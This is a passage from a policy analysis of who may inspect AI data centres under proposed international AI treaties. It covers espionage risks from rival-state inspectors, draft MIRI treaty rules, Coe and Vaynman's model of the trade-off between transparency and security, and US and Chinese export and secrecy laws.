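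Iran's conditions have changed since then. In August, Eslami wanted an agreed procedure for inspecting damaged sites in wartime, according to Press TV's *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026). In November, Iran told the IAEA that talks on monitoring could not proceed under threat of attack, but promised to resume its obligations once circumstances allowed, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed while it* (2026). On 29 November, Eslami ruled out inspections as long as the IAEA refused to condemn the strikes, according to Press TV's *Iran’s nuclear chief* (2026).

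The first two conditions are about safety. Nobody had previously needed rules for inspecting an enrichment plant that might be bombed again, and a ceasefire or an agreed procedure could address that concern. The demand for a condemnation is political, because a statement from the IAEA would not protect anyone at the site. The IAEA would need to control its information better to answer the charge of leaking, and neither a ceasefire nor a condemnation would do that.

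The concerns about safety and secrecy overlap because a report on which centrifuges survived, and where they are now, would be useful to anyone planning another attack. Iran can fear this without believing that any inspector is a spy, since the IAEA reports to a Board on which the United States sits. The IAEA also needs this information more than any other. Kelsey Davenport of the Arms Control Association warns in Defense One's *If Iran accepts new inspections, can the US even make them work?* (2026) that Iran may have moved centrifuges to a place the agency does not know about. By early December 2026 Iran had still not opened the bombed sites.

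### Spying on the inspectors

Inspectors are also targets of spying. Iraq eavesdropped on UNSCOM so thoroughly that Ekeus had protected rooms built inside the Baghdad headquarters for confidential conversations. He also worried that somebody was warning Iraq where teams were going, so he limited knowledge of the next site to himself, the mission planner and the operations officer. The team learned it only after arriving in Iraq.

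Preparations could still give away an inspection plan. UNSCOM once brought in divers to look for missile parts that Iraq had thrown into the Tigris. Ekeus said the Iraqis saw the rubber suits and heavy equipment on the plane and understood that the search would be underwater. An AI inspectorate might reveal its plans in the same way if it flew in the one specialist who knew a particular make of chip.

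In June 2025, Grossi said the IAEA had established that Iran had obtained some of the agency's confidential documents years earlier. A host that knows what inspectors suspect, and on what evidence, can prepare its answers or clean up a site before they arrive.

States that are not hosting an inspection may also have reasons to spy. In April 2018 the Dutch authorities caught four Russian military intelligence officers next to the OPCW's headquarters. Their car boot contained equipment for breaking into its wireless network. The OPCW was then working on the poisoning in Britain of a former Russian agent. The officers did not need a Russian on an inspection team, because every team's results came back to headquarters. An AI inspectorate's headquarters would be at least as attractive a target, since it might hold notes on the methods of several competing companies.

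### Employer, funding and reporting line

A ban on Americans would have stopped part of the spying in Iraq, since reportedly American agents planted the devices and American technicians installed the antennas. It would not have stopped Israel from supplying scanners or Britain from reading the results, and it would also have removed Americans who were only doing their jobs. Unlike those colleagues, the technicians also worked for an intelligence service. UNSCOM was poorly placed to discover this because it had let one government provide both the camera equipment and the people who maintained it.

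Secondment makes a second loyalty easier to hide, because everyone already knows that the inspector has another employer. Hiring inspectors directly removes that cover, although an intelligence service can still recruit a UN employee. Direct hiring also does not prevent spying through equipment. UNMOVIC's employment rules alone would not have revealed an antenna inside a relay box. Finding one requires an engineer who works for neither the supplier nor the host and has permission to open the box.

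Funding gives a government influence over inspectors mainly when that government can stop paying. Iraq's oil money supported two inspectorates without giving Iraq any control, because the Security Council decided how to spend it. The IAEA depends on dues that members can withhold. In June 2026 Grossi told the Board that €250 million was overdue and that the agency might be unable to pay its staff after mid-August. Matthew Sharp of MIT, quoted by Defense One, thinks the United States was probably a main cause of the shortfall. A government that can put salaries at risk can put pressure on inspectors of every nationality.

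Iran's accusation against Grossi, who is Argentine, is about what the head of the agency does with information after inspectors bring it back. Iran would have the same complaint even if it refused every American, French and German inspector.

In the Texas case, the American government would therefore want to know who pays the engineer from Beijing, who will employ the engineer after the inspection, and who reads the engineer's notes. It should ask the same about a Brazilian inspector, who might be on leave from a company with Chinese investors. The Beijing engineer's nationality would still matter even if the inspectorate paid the salary and the contract raised no concerns, because the Chinese government could put pressure on the engineer's relatives in China.

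## What a rival's inspector could learn at an AI site

Pressure on an inspector's family matters only if the inspector has learned something worth passing on, and that depends largely on the job. An inspector who counts chips in a data centre sees machines and cables, while one who reads training code sees some of the developer's most valuable secrets.

Harack, Trager and colleagues make a similar distinction in *Verification for International AI Governance*, between people who inspect hardware and people who examine code, data or models, whom they call assessors. They think a hardware inspector who walks into a data centre without instruments is very unlikely to pick up anything highly sensitive, because there is little to perceive besides the building's layout, the equipment and its connections, which the inspector came to check anyway. They are more cautious about assessors, whose memories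 can't be wiped after a test as a computer's can.

### Six kinds of information

The table runs roughly from the least damaging information to the most damaging.

| Information | Access that exposes it | Could an inspector carry it out in memory? |
|---|---|---|
| Site layout and power supply | A walk around the site | Yes, in outline; exact plans need a camera or a copy |
| Chip numbers and networking | Entry to the computer halls, or equipment lists | Totals, yes; a full wiring plan or a list of serial numbers needs notes or a device |
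| Staff identities | Meetings, interviews and entry records | Yes, apart from long lists |
| Test results that reveal capabilities | Watching tests or reading reports on them | Yes |
| Training methods | Reading code and training plans, or talking to engineers | The main ideas, yes; the complete code needs a device |
| Model weights | Access to the computers that store or run the model | No; this needs a device or a network connection |

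Outsiders can estimate a data centre's size from satellite images and get an approximate idea of the hardware inside from other sources, according to Harack and colleagues. A visit would add details such as how many halls are in use and how much more power the site could draw. A rival could use these to estimate when the host will be able to train a larger model.

An inspector could easily remember the total number of chips at a site, which limits the size of the training runs the site can support. An American inspector in Hangzhou who recorded the chips' serial numbers could also help Washington trace how restricted chips had reached China, even if they were being used only for permitted work.

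Many AI researchers put their names on published papers, so a staff list is often not very secret, but an inspector might also learn who has access to the model weights and who is unhappy at work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists staff interviews among six possible ways of verifying an agreement. However, an interviewer looking for someone willing to report a violation asks much the same questions as an intelligence officer looking for a source.

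Test results matter because governments are unsure what their rivals' models can do, as *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) points out. A host may want to preserve that uncertainty whether its model is better or worse than the rival thinks. Harack and colleagues mention the second possibility, in which verification exposes a state that has been bluffing about its power. One remedy is to tell the inspecting party only whether the model passed, which Baker and colleagues note reveals very little information. Several such tests can reveal more, however. Ten tests of increasing difficulty would place a model in one of eleven bands, which may be all that a rival's planners want to know.

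Training methods are the most valuable thing an inspector could memorize, and a single method may have taken months of failed experiments to find. A rival that learns about the failures can also skip those experiments. The inspecting party can't simply agree to ignore the code, because a state could use code to get around the rules. Harack and colleagues note that Microsoft and Huawei have let governments examine their secret source code in tightly controlled rooms. But those companies had products to sell to those governments, and an American developer would have no such reason to welcome a Chinese inspector.

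No inspector could memorise a model's weights. A model with 500 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up a terabyte, and memorising one weight per second would take about 16,000 years. But a memory card the size of a fingernail can hold a terabyte, so the host has to worry about what inspectors bring in and whether anyone leaves them alone with a computer.

Guards can search a Brazilian inspector for memory cards as easily as a Chinese one, so protecting the weights is a weaker reason to care about an inspector's nationality than protecting the training methods. Losing the weights would do more immediate damage, but losing the methods might do more over a few years. Stolen weights go out of date when the developer trains a better model, while a good method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards.

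### Tampering and targeting

An inspector who can touch the equipment could also alter it. Harack and colleagues warn that physical access to hardware might let a state extract protected data or add code that changes how a system behaves. The security features built into chips offer limited protection. Baker and colleagues report several cases in which individual researchers on small budgets got past the hardware security of leading companies, and an intelligence service has far more money. A host would notice crude sabotage but might mistake a subtle change for an ordinary fault.

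Instruments that inspectors leave behind carry the same risk, as UNSCOM's camera system reportedly did in Iraq. Taking chips away for testing might be worse. Harack and colleagues point out that if the inspecting party tested a chip in a laboratory the host could not see into, the host could reasonably fear that someone there had modified it.

Tampering takes tools and preparation but not much knowledge of AI. A host that refused only the rival's AI experts could still admit a technician with a doctored sensor. A cheating host could also exploit the fear of tampering by blaming inspectors for inconsistencies in its logs.

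Some of what inspectors see would help an enemy attack the site. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, mention that spies on an inspection team could recruit sources or gather intelligence for limited strikes. At a data centre, they might note which buildings hold the newest chips and what the site depends on for power and cooling.

Governments would worry most about what inspectors could learn at sites whose chips their armed forces rely on. Harack and colleagues expect militaries to resist revealing where all their chips are, and add that the locations could help someone plan a cyberattack even in peacetime. Civilian sites are less sensitive unless they also run military work, which may be common because AI models have so many uses. Hickey cites Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe's argument that inspections are more likely to expose military weaknesses when both civilians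 and the armed forces use a technology widely. Harack and colleagues advise keeping military equipment away from AI data centres. This would help, but it would not separate civilian and military jobs that share the same chips.

States have accepted comparable exposure before. Baker notes that nearly all states agreed to disclose the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. This precedent only partly applies to AI, because each superpower also had missiles on submarines at sea and could retaliate after losing its bases. A country with most of its best chips in a few large data centres would have no comparable backup if it lost them.

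Harack and colleagues describe an arrangement in which states would train models only in large data centres at known locations, and run finished models on chips in containers whose locations stayed secret. A state that began to leave the agreement would put its training sites at risk of attack, and this vulnerability would help hold the agreement together. A surprise attack would be less tempting, though, because the victim would probably keep some of the computing power that its forces relied on.

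### How much an inspector would add to existing leaks

AI secrets already get out through employees, hackers and the companies' own publications. Admitting an inspector therefore harms the host only to the extent that the rival learns things it would not have learned anyway.

The best-documented recent case involves an employee, Linwei Ding, a Chinese national who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding copied more than two thousand pages of confidential material to a personal account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described Google's AI chips, a network card that helps the chips exchange data quickly, and the software that makes thousands of them work as one supercomputer. During the same period, Ding was discussing a senior job at one Chinese technology company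 and setting up another, and he told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven counts of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts, finding too little evidence that Ding had intended or known that his conduct would benefit China's government, but let the theft verdict stand (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has since put sanctions on his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over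 US AI trade-secret theft*).

After the August ruling, the case is good evidence of how much an insider can take, but it does little to show that Beijing was behind the copying. Few inspectors would have Ding's opportunities. He worked at Google for more than four years with access to its network, while an inspector might spend a week on site under escort. Google cut off Ding's access only in December 2023, after he had given a public presentation at a Chinese technology conference, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026). That was about 19 months after the copying began. A government that kept every Chinese engineer off the inspection teams would still face the larger risk from companies' own employees.

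In other respects, an inspector could be more dangerous than an employee. A foreign government may choose the inspector, tell them what to look for and question them afterwards. Ding risked prison, but arms control treaties commonly give inspectors immunity similar to a diplomat's. Inspectors might also go straight to the most sensitive work, because that is what needs checking, while many employees of an AI company never see it.

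The verdict also casts some doubt on whether an inspector can look at hardware connections harmlessly. The jury found that information about how Google links its chips was a trade secret. Ding had detailed documents, and someone looking at cables would learn much less. But an experienced network engineer might still learn enough for a rival to find it worthwhile to send one as an inspector.

Ding's lawyers argued that Google had already published much of the technology in its patents. One of them compared the copied material to a piece of a puzzle, worth little without the billions that Google had spent on infrastructure. This did not persuade the jury, but the comparison helps in assessing the risk from inspectors. A remembered training method is worth most to an organisation that already has the other things it needs, such as chips and experienced engineers. China's leading developers have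 these, but most countries that might supply third-country inspectors do not. A leak to one of those countries would therefore do the host less harm, provided it went no further.

Hacking is harder to compare, because thieves and victims both have reasons to keep quiet about it. Harack and colleagues think that intelligence agencies sometimes learn details of foreign AI programmes, but that even great powers with excellent hackers can't rely on doing so. They also describe an extreme case in which spying has already revealed everything an inspection might, so admitting inspectors reveals nothing more. A host can rarely be sure that this is the case. Hackers are probably a greater danger to the weights than inspectors are, since they can copy a file from another continent. An inspector is better placed to learn things that engineers know but never wrote down.

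### Why too little access and too much can both prevent a deal

Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because inspectors may learn things that would help their own government in a war or an arms race. States spend enormous sums on weapons, although rivals could often reach the same balance of power more cheaply by agreeing to limits. Fear of cheating does not fully explain the lack of agreements, they argue, because a state can prove its good faith by letting inspectors in.

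Their mathematical model has one state that might arm and another that monitors it. For a deal to work, access has to meet two requirements:

- **Transparency:** inspectors need enough access to make cheating a bad bet. The minimum rises if the state could arm quickly, or if arming would greatly increase its power.
- **Security:** access must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would do better to attack or build up its own forces than to keep the deal. This sets a maximum.

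Any amount of access between the minimum and the maximum can support a deal, but no amount can if the minimum is higher than the maximum. In the model, a deal is always possible when inspection reveals nothing that would help the monitoring state in a conflict, however strong the temptation to cheat.

How much an inspector could learn depends on what the deal limits and what else is nearby. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing nuclear material with a ban on turning it into bombs. Producing the material takes a long time and requires a few large plants. Making the bombs is quicker, could happen at many military bases and can look like ordinary explosives testing, so inspectors would have to intrude much further. A banned training run shares features with both. The largest runs need thousands of chips for months, but they look much like permitted work, and the evidence of a violation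 is in the same code and logs as the developer's secrets.

The historical evidence for the theory is fairly good. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of its forces for fear that they would reveal weaknesses. The most successful arms limits of that period covered large warships, which governments could count through ordinary espionage. The evidence from Iraq is less clear. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it expected the United States to use them to overthrow Saddam Hussein, rather than because it had something to hide. That fits the later years, but Iraq concealed parts of its weapons programmes for some time after the Gulf War, so fear of being overthrown cannot explain all of its obstruction.

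The security requirement could be harder to meet for AI than it was for missiles. Inspectors learn little about building better missiles by watching them leave a factory, but they may learn how to build better AI by reading training code. The inspecting party could then use the host's methods to get ahead in AI.

### An illustrative example

The numbers in this example are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. Let *a* be the access the host grants, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), and suppose the chance of detecting a violation equals *a*. The inspecting party will sign only if that chance is at least 0.6. The deal is worth 15 to the host. The host's expected loss from leaks is 40*a* with a rival-state inspector and 10*a* with a third-country inspector.

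The host will grant access until the expected loss equals the value of the deal. With a rival-state inspector, 40*a* = 15 gives *a* = 0.375, well below the 0.6 needed for a deal, so no deal is possible. With a third-country inspector, 10*a* = 15 gives *a* = 1.5. Full access is only *a* = 1, so the host can grant it and still benefit from the deal.

| Access (*a*) | Enough for the inspecting party? | Host's net gain, rival-state inspector | Host's net gain, third-country inspector |
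|---|---|---|---|
| 0.375 | No | 0 | 11.25 |
| 0.6 | Yes | −9 | 9 |
| 1 | Yes | −25 | 5 |

Even with a third-country inspector, the two sides would disagree about how much access to allow. The host would prefer to stop at 0.6, where it gains 9, while the inspecting party would want as much access as it can get.

There are also ways to reach a deal without changing the inspector's nationality. At *a* = 0.6, safeguards that cut the host's expected loss from 40*a* to 25*a* would let it break even, making the rival-state inspector just acceptable. The host could also accept that inspector without any safeguards if the deal were worth 24 to it instead of 15. A government might value a deal that highly if it came to see uncontrolled AI as a serious danger to itself.

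The example assumes that both inspectors are equally good at finding violations. If the third-country team were half as likely to detect one, full access would give a detection chance of only 0.5, and neither inspector would make a deal possible. The figure of 10*a* also depends on the third country not sharing what it learns.

The kind of access matters a great deal in practice, and a single number for access leaves it out. Walking through the computer halls exposes very different secrets from reading the training code, and the host's loss probably jumps when the inspector opens the code rather than rising in proportion to access. A host might find some kinds of access that reveal a lot about compliance and little else, in which case it could reach 0.6 while giving away fewer secrets than the example suggests.

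The gains and losses may also fall on different parties. The American government would get most of the benefit from a deal, while a company in Texas would suffer much of the loss if its training method leaked. The company could therefore lobby against a deal that was good for the country as a whole. The example also leaves out what the United States would learn from its own inspections in Hangzhou. Coe and Vaynman find similar results when both states can arm and each can monitor the other, but leaks in the two directions need not offset each other, because the country with the better methods has more to lose.

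Finally, the example has no false alarms. Coe and Vaynman make the same assumption, so inspectors in their model can miss a violation but never report one that did not happen. False alarms seem likely at a data centre, since a gap in the log may be a bookkeeping error. Clearing one up could mean showing the inspectors more of the code, so a host that had agreed to 0.6 might come under pressure to grant more.

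## Who would inspect under AI treaty proposals, and which national laws stand in the way

At least two draft AI treaties contain rules on who may inspect, and both come from people at MIRI. One is the November 2025 agreement by Scher and colleagues, the basis for the Texas example. The other is on If Anyone Builds It, the website for a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The two drafts share much of their wording, so the differences are probably deliberate.

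Under both drafts, a member state can request a challenge inspection of a suspected site. The host must open the site within 24 hours of the decision to inspect, but no country has to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year. The host and the requesting state must both approve the inspection team.

| Rule | If Anyone Builds It | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who must agree to the inspection | A majority of the executive council | Every member of the executive council, which begins with the United States and China |
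| Who can be on the team | Officials of the treaty's own agency | Inspectors from approved lists; no rule on who employs them |
| Who can change the limit of 20 | A majority of the council | The council, by consensus |

If the council has only two members, a majority requires both, so the majority and consensus rules differ only once a third state has a seat. With three members, a majority rule would let China and one other state send inspectors to Texas against American wishes. Under the consensus rule, the United States could block that inspection, and China could block one in Hangzhou. Scher and colleagues' draft does not require a state under suspicion to abstain.

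If the council must decide by consensus, the host veto matters little to the United States and China, the two countries most worried about each other's inspectors. The United States would not need to strike a Chinese engineer from a list if it could block the whole inspection. A country without a council seat could not block an inspection, so its main formal defence would be to refuse inspectors.

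Scher and colleagues gave the two powers this control because they think no AI agreement is viable without both. They also expect each power to rely on its own intelligence services. If China blocked an inspection, the United States could still watch the site by satellite or impose sanctions. With credible evidence of a violation, it could sabotage or bomb the site as a last resort. Inspections are meant to spare governments from having to choose between doing very little and doing something very dangerous, but a consensus rule makes them unavailable when they would be most useful.

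### When a host refuses an inspector

Under both drafts, the treaty body works with member states to maintain lists of approved inspectors. The lists suggest that states approve inspectors in advance, but no clause stops a host from withdrawing its approval later. Neither draft sets a deadline for approving an inspector or requires a replacement when a host refuses one.

Suppose the council orders an inspection of a data centre in Lyon at noon on Monday, and France must open the site by noon on Tuesday. On Monday evening, France withdraws its approval of the only two team members who can read a training log. Neither draft forbids this. France opens the site on time, but nobody on the team that arrives can understand the records. The chemical weapons rule would prevent this, because it stops a host from removing inspectors once it has notice of an inspection.

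The requesting state's right to approve the team is a useful addition because it lets a state that fears a weak inspection reject inspectors it considers unqualified, although the state cannot make the host accept better ones. But both drafts also let the council propose an inspection based on the treaty body's own analysis. In that case there is no requesting state, and the drafts do not specify who would approve the team in its place.

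During the 24 hours before access, officials from a member state may search people and vehicles leaving the site. As the clause reads, those officials do not need the host's approval. Chinese officials could in principle search cars outside a Texas data centre while the US government is still objecting to Chinese engineers on the team. These searches might catch someone carrying out chips, but they would not stop anyone inside from deleting logs.

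Scher and colleagues' draft has no procedure for approving inspectors for routine work. It requires inspectors representing the United States and China at every supervised training run but has no rule on whether the host may reject a particular person or on inspectors' visas. The requirement applies in every member country, so a French company would need American and Chinese approval for a supervised run in Lyon, but French inspectors would have no matching right over a run in Texas.

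### What the two powers would see

The same draft would also let the two powers place auditors for long periods in selected organisations, which could include former AI research companies and projects that are hard to distinguish from banned research. A resident auditor poses a much greater risk to secrecy than a visitor, because someone who works in a building for a year will hear about undocumented methods. American and Chinese officials could also interview researchers, and the researcher's own government could supervise. Supervision might deter improper questions, but it might equally discourage researchers from answering honestly.

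The treaty body must give the United States and China everything it receives or generates that bears on compliance, whoever collected it, and it "does not filter or withhold information" from either. This lets each government reach its own conclusions, which seems necessary when they trust each other so little. The rule also removes much of the benefit of sending a third-country inspector, because Beijing would still receive any compliance information that a Brazilian inspector reported from Texas.

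Read literally, the rule covers training code. A company's report on a supervised run must include all of its code, although the treaty body's staff may have to read it at the site. An American company's code could go to China even if the company kept every Chinese engineer out of its building. Scher and colleagues probably did not intend this, since their draft also requires the treaty body to protect commercial secrets. Another article bars states from gaining access to models they did not train unless the owner agrees, but there is no equivalent for code.

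In challenge inspections, the inspectors decide what to leave out. They must take "absolute care" with sensitive information and pass on only what is relevant to the agreement. No later step removes what they write down, so a host has good reason to care who the inspectors are.

The draft allows exceptions for sites that matter to national security, where foreign inspectors might get less physical access and inspections might rely more on automated monitoring. These limits would apply to Brazilian inspectors as well as Chinese ones. Scher and colleagues admit that other states may think it unfair to treat sites differently. Scher and Thiergart had already warned that inspecting data centres that run a government's classified networks may be politically difficult. They preferred to track AI chips, partly because most data centres do not contain any.

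The automated monitoring isn't ready. If the treaty body cannot verify what a site's chips are doing, the chips must be switched off, which would be a serious loss for a country that wanted to keep inspectors out. However, each council member can veto the treaty body's decisions, so the United States and China could keep their own sensitive chips running while other countries could not.

### Rival inspectors or a third party

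Baker and colleagues argue that a host may trust a third party more readily than a rival to act in good faith and not steal information or compromise equipment. But a third-party inspectorate may take longer to set up and may be less effective, particularly because it lacks the intelligence capabilities of a major state. Governments could share intelligence with it, as they did with UNSCOM, but this could create the same dangers.

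One proposed compromise is that a national verification office could hire citizens of third countries to conduct interviews. China's office might employ a Brazilian to question engineers in Texas. This would address the American worry that China could pressure an inspector through relatives living there, since the Brazilian's relatives probably wouldn't. It would do little about other American worries, because the Chinese government would still pay the inspector's salary and read the notes. The compromise works best for a host that objects to the inspectors' nationality itself, or to how it would look to have a rival's officials in the building.

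Smaller countries might not need inspectors of their own. Baker and colleagues point out that a third country could trust the United States and China to check on each other, because each has its own reasons to catch the other's violations. That seems right for violations that threaten the rival, but it is less convincing for those both powers would like to overlook, such as exceeding a limit that neither wants to keep.

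Harack and colleagues ask whether foreigners need to inspect the site. In direct verification, a foreign state or an international body examines the activity itself, while in indirect verification a domestic regulator examines it and outsiders assess the regulator. An international body could certify that a country has written the agreed standards into its laws, much as happens in civil aviation and shipping. States could also send experts to review one another's compliance, as members of the Financial Action Task Force already do for its anti-money-laundering standards.

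An indirect system would make the Texas case much easier for Washington. An American inspector would read the code, and the engineer from Beijing would review the American regulator's procedures in an office. Harack and colleagues expect inspected states to prefer this because it protects secrecy, and inspecting states to prefer direct verification because it gives them more reliable information. They do not choose between the two, and they take no position on whether AI needs an international institution. Indirect verification looks too weak on its own for a ban that rivals badly want to evade, because even if the American regulator were honest, China would have to rely on its account of what was in the code.

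*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes an IAEA-style agency that comes closer to direct inspection. The agency would monitor companies and data centres, and its own auditors might eventually enter them. Only countries whose domestic rules the agency had certified could import advanced chips. A country that refused inspectors could then lose its chip supply, which is a stronger and quicker penalty than any the IAEA can impose. This would work well against importers but do little to the United States, whose companies design most of the chips, and its effect on China would shrink each year as Chinese chipmakers improve.

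Andersson Sundén and colleagues want a new inspectorate modelled on the OPCW. It would start with continuous monitoring of data on electricity grids, chip exports and cloud computing. Inspectors would visit a site after an anomaly or a member state's request, and would routinely visit the most important sites. Certain anomalies would automatically trigger a challenge inspection. The team proposes this because states have tended not to request challenge inspections when the suspect has a powerful ally. The automatic trigger is almost the opposite of the MIRI draft's consensus rule, which gives that ally a vote.

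Inspections triggered automatically would need a new rule on nationality. The chemical weapons treaty keeps the accusing country's citizens off the inspection team, but when a computer flags unusual power use in Texas, there is no accusing country. Chinese inspectors would be eligible unless the AI treaty added a separate exclusion. The trigger might also be less neutral than it sounds, because the United States and China would first argue over what counts as an anomaly.

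### Could human inspectors do it alone?

In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools for pacing automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the request. A week later, *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argued that the tools already existed. It proposes "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors work inside the other country's leading AI companies.

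The inspectors would have broad physical access and read-only access to a company's internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. According to AI Frontiers, most AI companies already record their employees' screens and keystrokes, so letting inspectors see them would require little new equipment. AI agents could search the material for signs of a violation. To enforce a limit on AI systems that do AI research by themselves, inspectors might start by checking what the jobs using the most computing power were for.

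Letting foreign inspectors read a known company's internal messages is a plausible way to catch violations there. A banned project needs people who talk to each other, and it is hard to run one for months while inspectors are reading the messages. But the inspectors would depend on the company's own records, and a company with its government's help could keep the banned work off the systems they inspect, perhaps by doing it at another site.

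To find hidden projects, AI Frontiers proposes counting chips. Inspectors would compare chipmakers' production and sales records with what the visible projects declare, then check the result against satellite images and electricity data. This should expose a very large hidden project, but errors in the count could hide a smaller one. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia would ship 1.5 to 2 million H100 chips in 2024. Ten thousand chips, less than 1% of that total, could complete a training run banned under the MIRI draft in little more than a day.

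On espionage, the commentary argues that AI companies already leak so much that little is left to protect, and that a country trying to race ahead would soon lose its secrets anyway.

But whole-lab inspection would give a rival far more information than the known leaks have. Linwei Ding copied some two thousand pages from Google over about a year, whereas these inspectors could search all of a company's code. The commentary compares them to the Americans and Russians who counted each other's nuclear warheads, but an inspector who read an AI lab's messages for a year would also learn a good deal about how to run the lab.

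AI Frontiers does not discuss whether a host could refuse a particular inspector. If a country refused or later withdrew access altogether, the commentary's fallback is to pressure it through export controls or sabotage of chip suppliers and training runs. The proposal therefore needs unusual political will, as its supporters accept. A government frightened enough by AI to have that will might well admit a rival's engineers, but its laws might still block them.

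### American export law

Even if Washington approves the engineer from Beijing and issues a visa, American law could still stop the company from showing the engineer what the treaty requires. Under the "deemed export" rule, sharing controlled technology with a foreign national counts as an export, even if the conversation takes place in Texas. The company must first obtain a licence from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. Inspectors spend most of their time looking at equipment, and letting a foreign national do that without a licence can break the rule if it reveals controlled technology.

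Scher and colleagues list the deemed export rule among the existing laws that the United States could use to keep restricted AI research from spreading. They do not discuss how the rule would affect inspectors, and the draft's inspection articles contain no exemption from it.

The rule depends on citizenship and immigration status, and it exempts US permanent residents. A Chinese citizen with a green card could therefore read controlled code as an employee, while the engineer from Beijing would need a licence to inspect the same code. A Brazilian inspector would have an advantage because fewer technologies need a licence for Brazil than for China, but could lose it if the company knew that the inspector would pass the information to Beijing. Under the MIRI draft, the company would know this because it is written in the treaty.

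What the rule covers at an AI site depends on which technologies are on the control list, which the US government has changed repeatedly since 2022. In 2025 the list covered technology for designing and making advanced chips but had no general entry for the code or methods used to train AI models. The Commerce Department added the weights of the most advanced closed models in January of that year, then announced in May that it would rescind the rule that added them. The law therefore restricts an inspector who checks a chip against its design for tampering more than one who reads training code, even though the code may be the more valuable secret. The government could add training methods at any time, and the prospect of Chinese inspectors reading them would be an obvious reason to do so.

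Military technology comes under separate State Department rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, and American policy is to refuse licences for China under them. A data centre that ran both weapons work and commercial jobs would need either a special exemption or a reliable way to keep the two apart.

### Chinese secrecy and export law

An American inspector in Hangzhou would face broader and vaguer laws. China's revised Counter-Espionage Law, in force since July 2023, extends the definition of espionage beyond state secrets to other documents, data and materials that concern national security and interests, but does not define those interests. An AI company's training log could plausibly qualify, particularly if the company also worked for the armed forces.

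China's revised State Secrets Law, in force since May 2024, covers secrets in science and technology. It also requires state bodies to protect "work secrets", information that falls short of a state secret but could do harm if leaked. A company might be unsure whether a record an inspector requested was secret, and refusing would be safer.

China also has a counterpart to the deemed export rule. Its Export Control Law of 2020 covers controlled items, including technical data, that Chinese citizens or organisations provide to foreigners. Lawyers generally read this as applying to transfers inside China. Since 2020, a separate catalogue of technologies that exporters need permission to send abroad has included some kinds of AI.

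These laws would put the people who answer an inspector's questions at the greatest risk. Treaties often give inspectors immunity, but the engineers they interview have none. An engineer in Hangzhou might commit a crime by explaining a gap in the log to an American inspector, even if the explanation showed that the company had not cheated. Most people would say as little as possible, and the inspector could not tell whether they feared the law or were hiding a violation.

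Scher and colleagues' draft protects part of this group by barring states from prosecuting or otherwise punishing anyone who reports a violation in good faith. The clause does not clearly cover employees who answer routine questions and have no violation to report, and inspectors would mostly talk to such employees.

### What a treaty would have to exempt

American export rules offer a modest precedent in a licence exception that allows certain exports to the IAEA and the OPCW for official inspection work without a separate licence each time. Congress and the Commerce Department could fairly easily create a similar exception for an AI inspectorate that did not share its findings with member governments. But under the MIRI draft, China would both send inspectors and receive the findings. An exemption would therefore have to permit some exports of AI secrets to the Chinese state, and the treaty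 would need to list which ones.

The simplest rule would be for a host's approval of an inspector to count as every licence and secrecy clearance needed for the tasks in the treaty. Otherwise the host could still block an inspector its foreign ministry had approved, by having its export office leave the licence application unanswered. A rule that treats silence as consent, like the one in the IAEA's Additional Protocol, would not help if it covered only the foreign ministry's decision. A single approval would force the host to settle its legal objections before it knew which site the inspector would visit.

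The exemption should protect local companies and their staff when they give inspectors what the treaty requires. It should not protect an inspector who photographs an unrelated military project, because few governments would agree to an exemption that did. Some cases would be harder to judge, such as an engineer who explained more than the inspector had asked. A treaty could send those cases to a joint commission before anyone faced prosecution, though China and the United States would both find it difficult to suspend their espionage laws while the commission deliberated.

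The MIRI draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would require states to change their laws where necessary to punish banned research, but its inspection articles do not require them to change laws that would keep inspectors out. States would have only 120 days after the agreement took effect to declare their large groups of chips and bring them under monitoring, so they would need exemptions from those laws in place before it took effect. Congress was slower with the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the United States joined in 1997, and did not pass the law to implement it until 1998. Congress might also attach conditions to an AI treaty, as it did when it barred nationals of certain countries from IAEA inspections in the United States.

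## What excluding nationalities costs in competence

When a host rejects all inspectors of one nationality, the inspectorate loses that country's engineers. The loss would be unusually large for AI because two countries, the United States and China, train and employ most of the leading researchers. The chemical weapons rule for challenge inspections bars nationals of both the accuser and the accused, so if it applied to AI, a dispute between the two countries would exclude inspectors from both.

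### How far the pool shrinks

The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (Damien Ma and Binyi Yang, September 2026) has the best recent figures. It traces the careers of more than 10,000 of the 25,677 authors with papers at the 2025 NeurIPS, one of the most selective AI conferences. Of those traced, 57% took their first degree in China and 13% in the United States, while 41% worked in China and 34% in the United States. Three years earlier, the workplace shares were 27% in China and 46% in the United States.

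Excluding one or both countries would leave the following shares of these researchers:

| Who is excluded | Left, judging by first degree | Left, judging by workplace |
|---|---|---|
| Americans | 87% | 66% |
| Chinese | 43% | 59% |
| Both | 30% | 25% |

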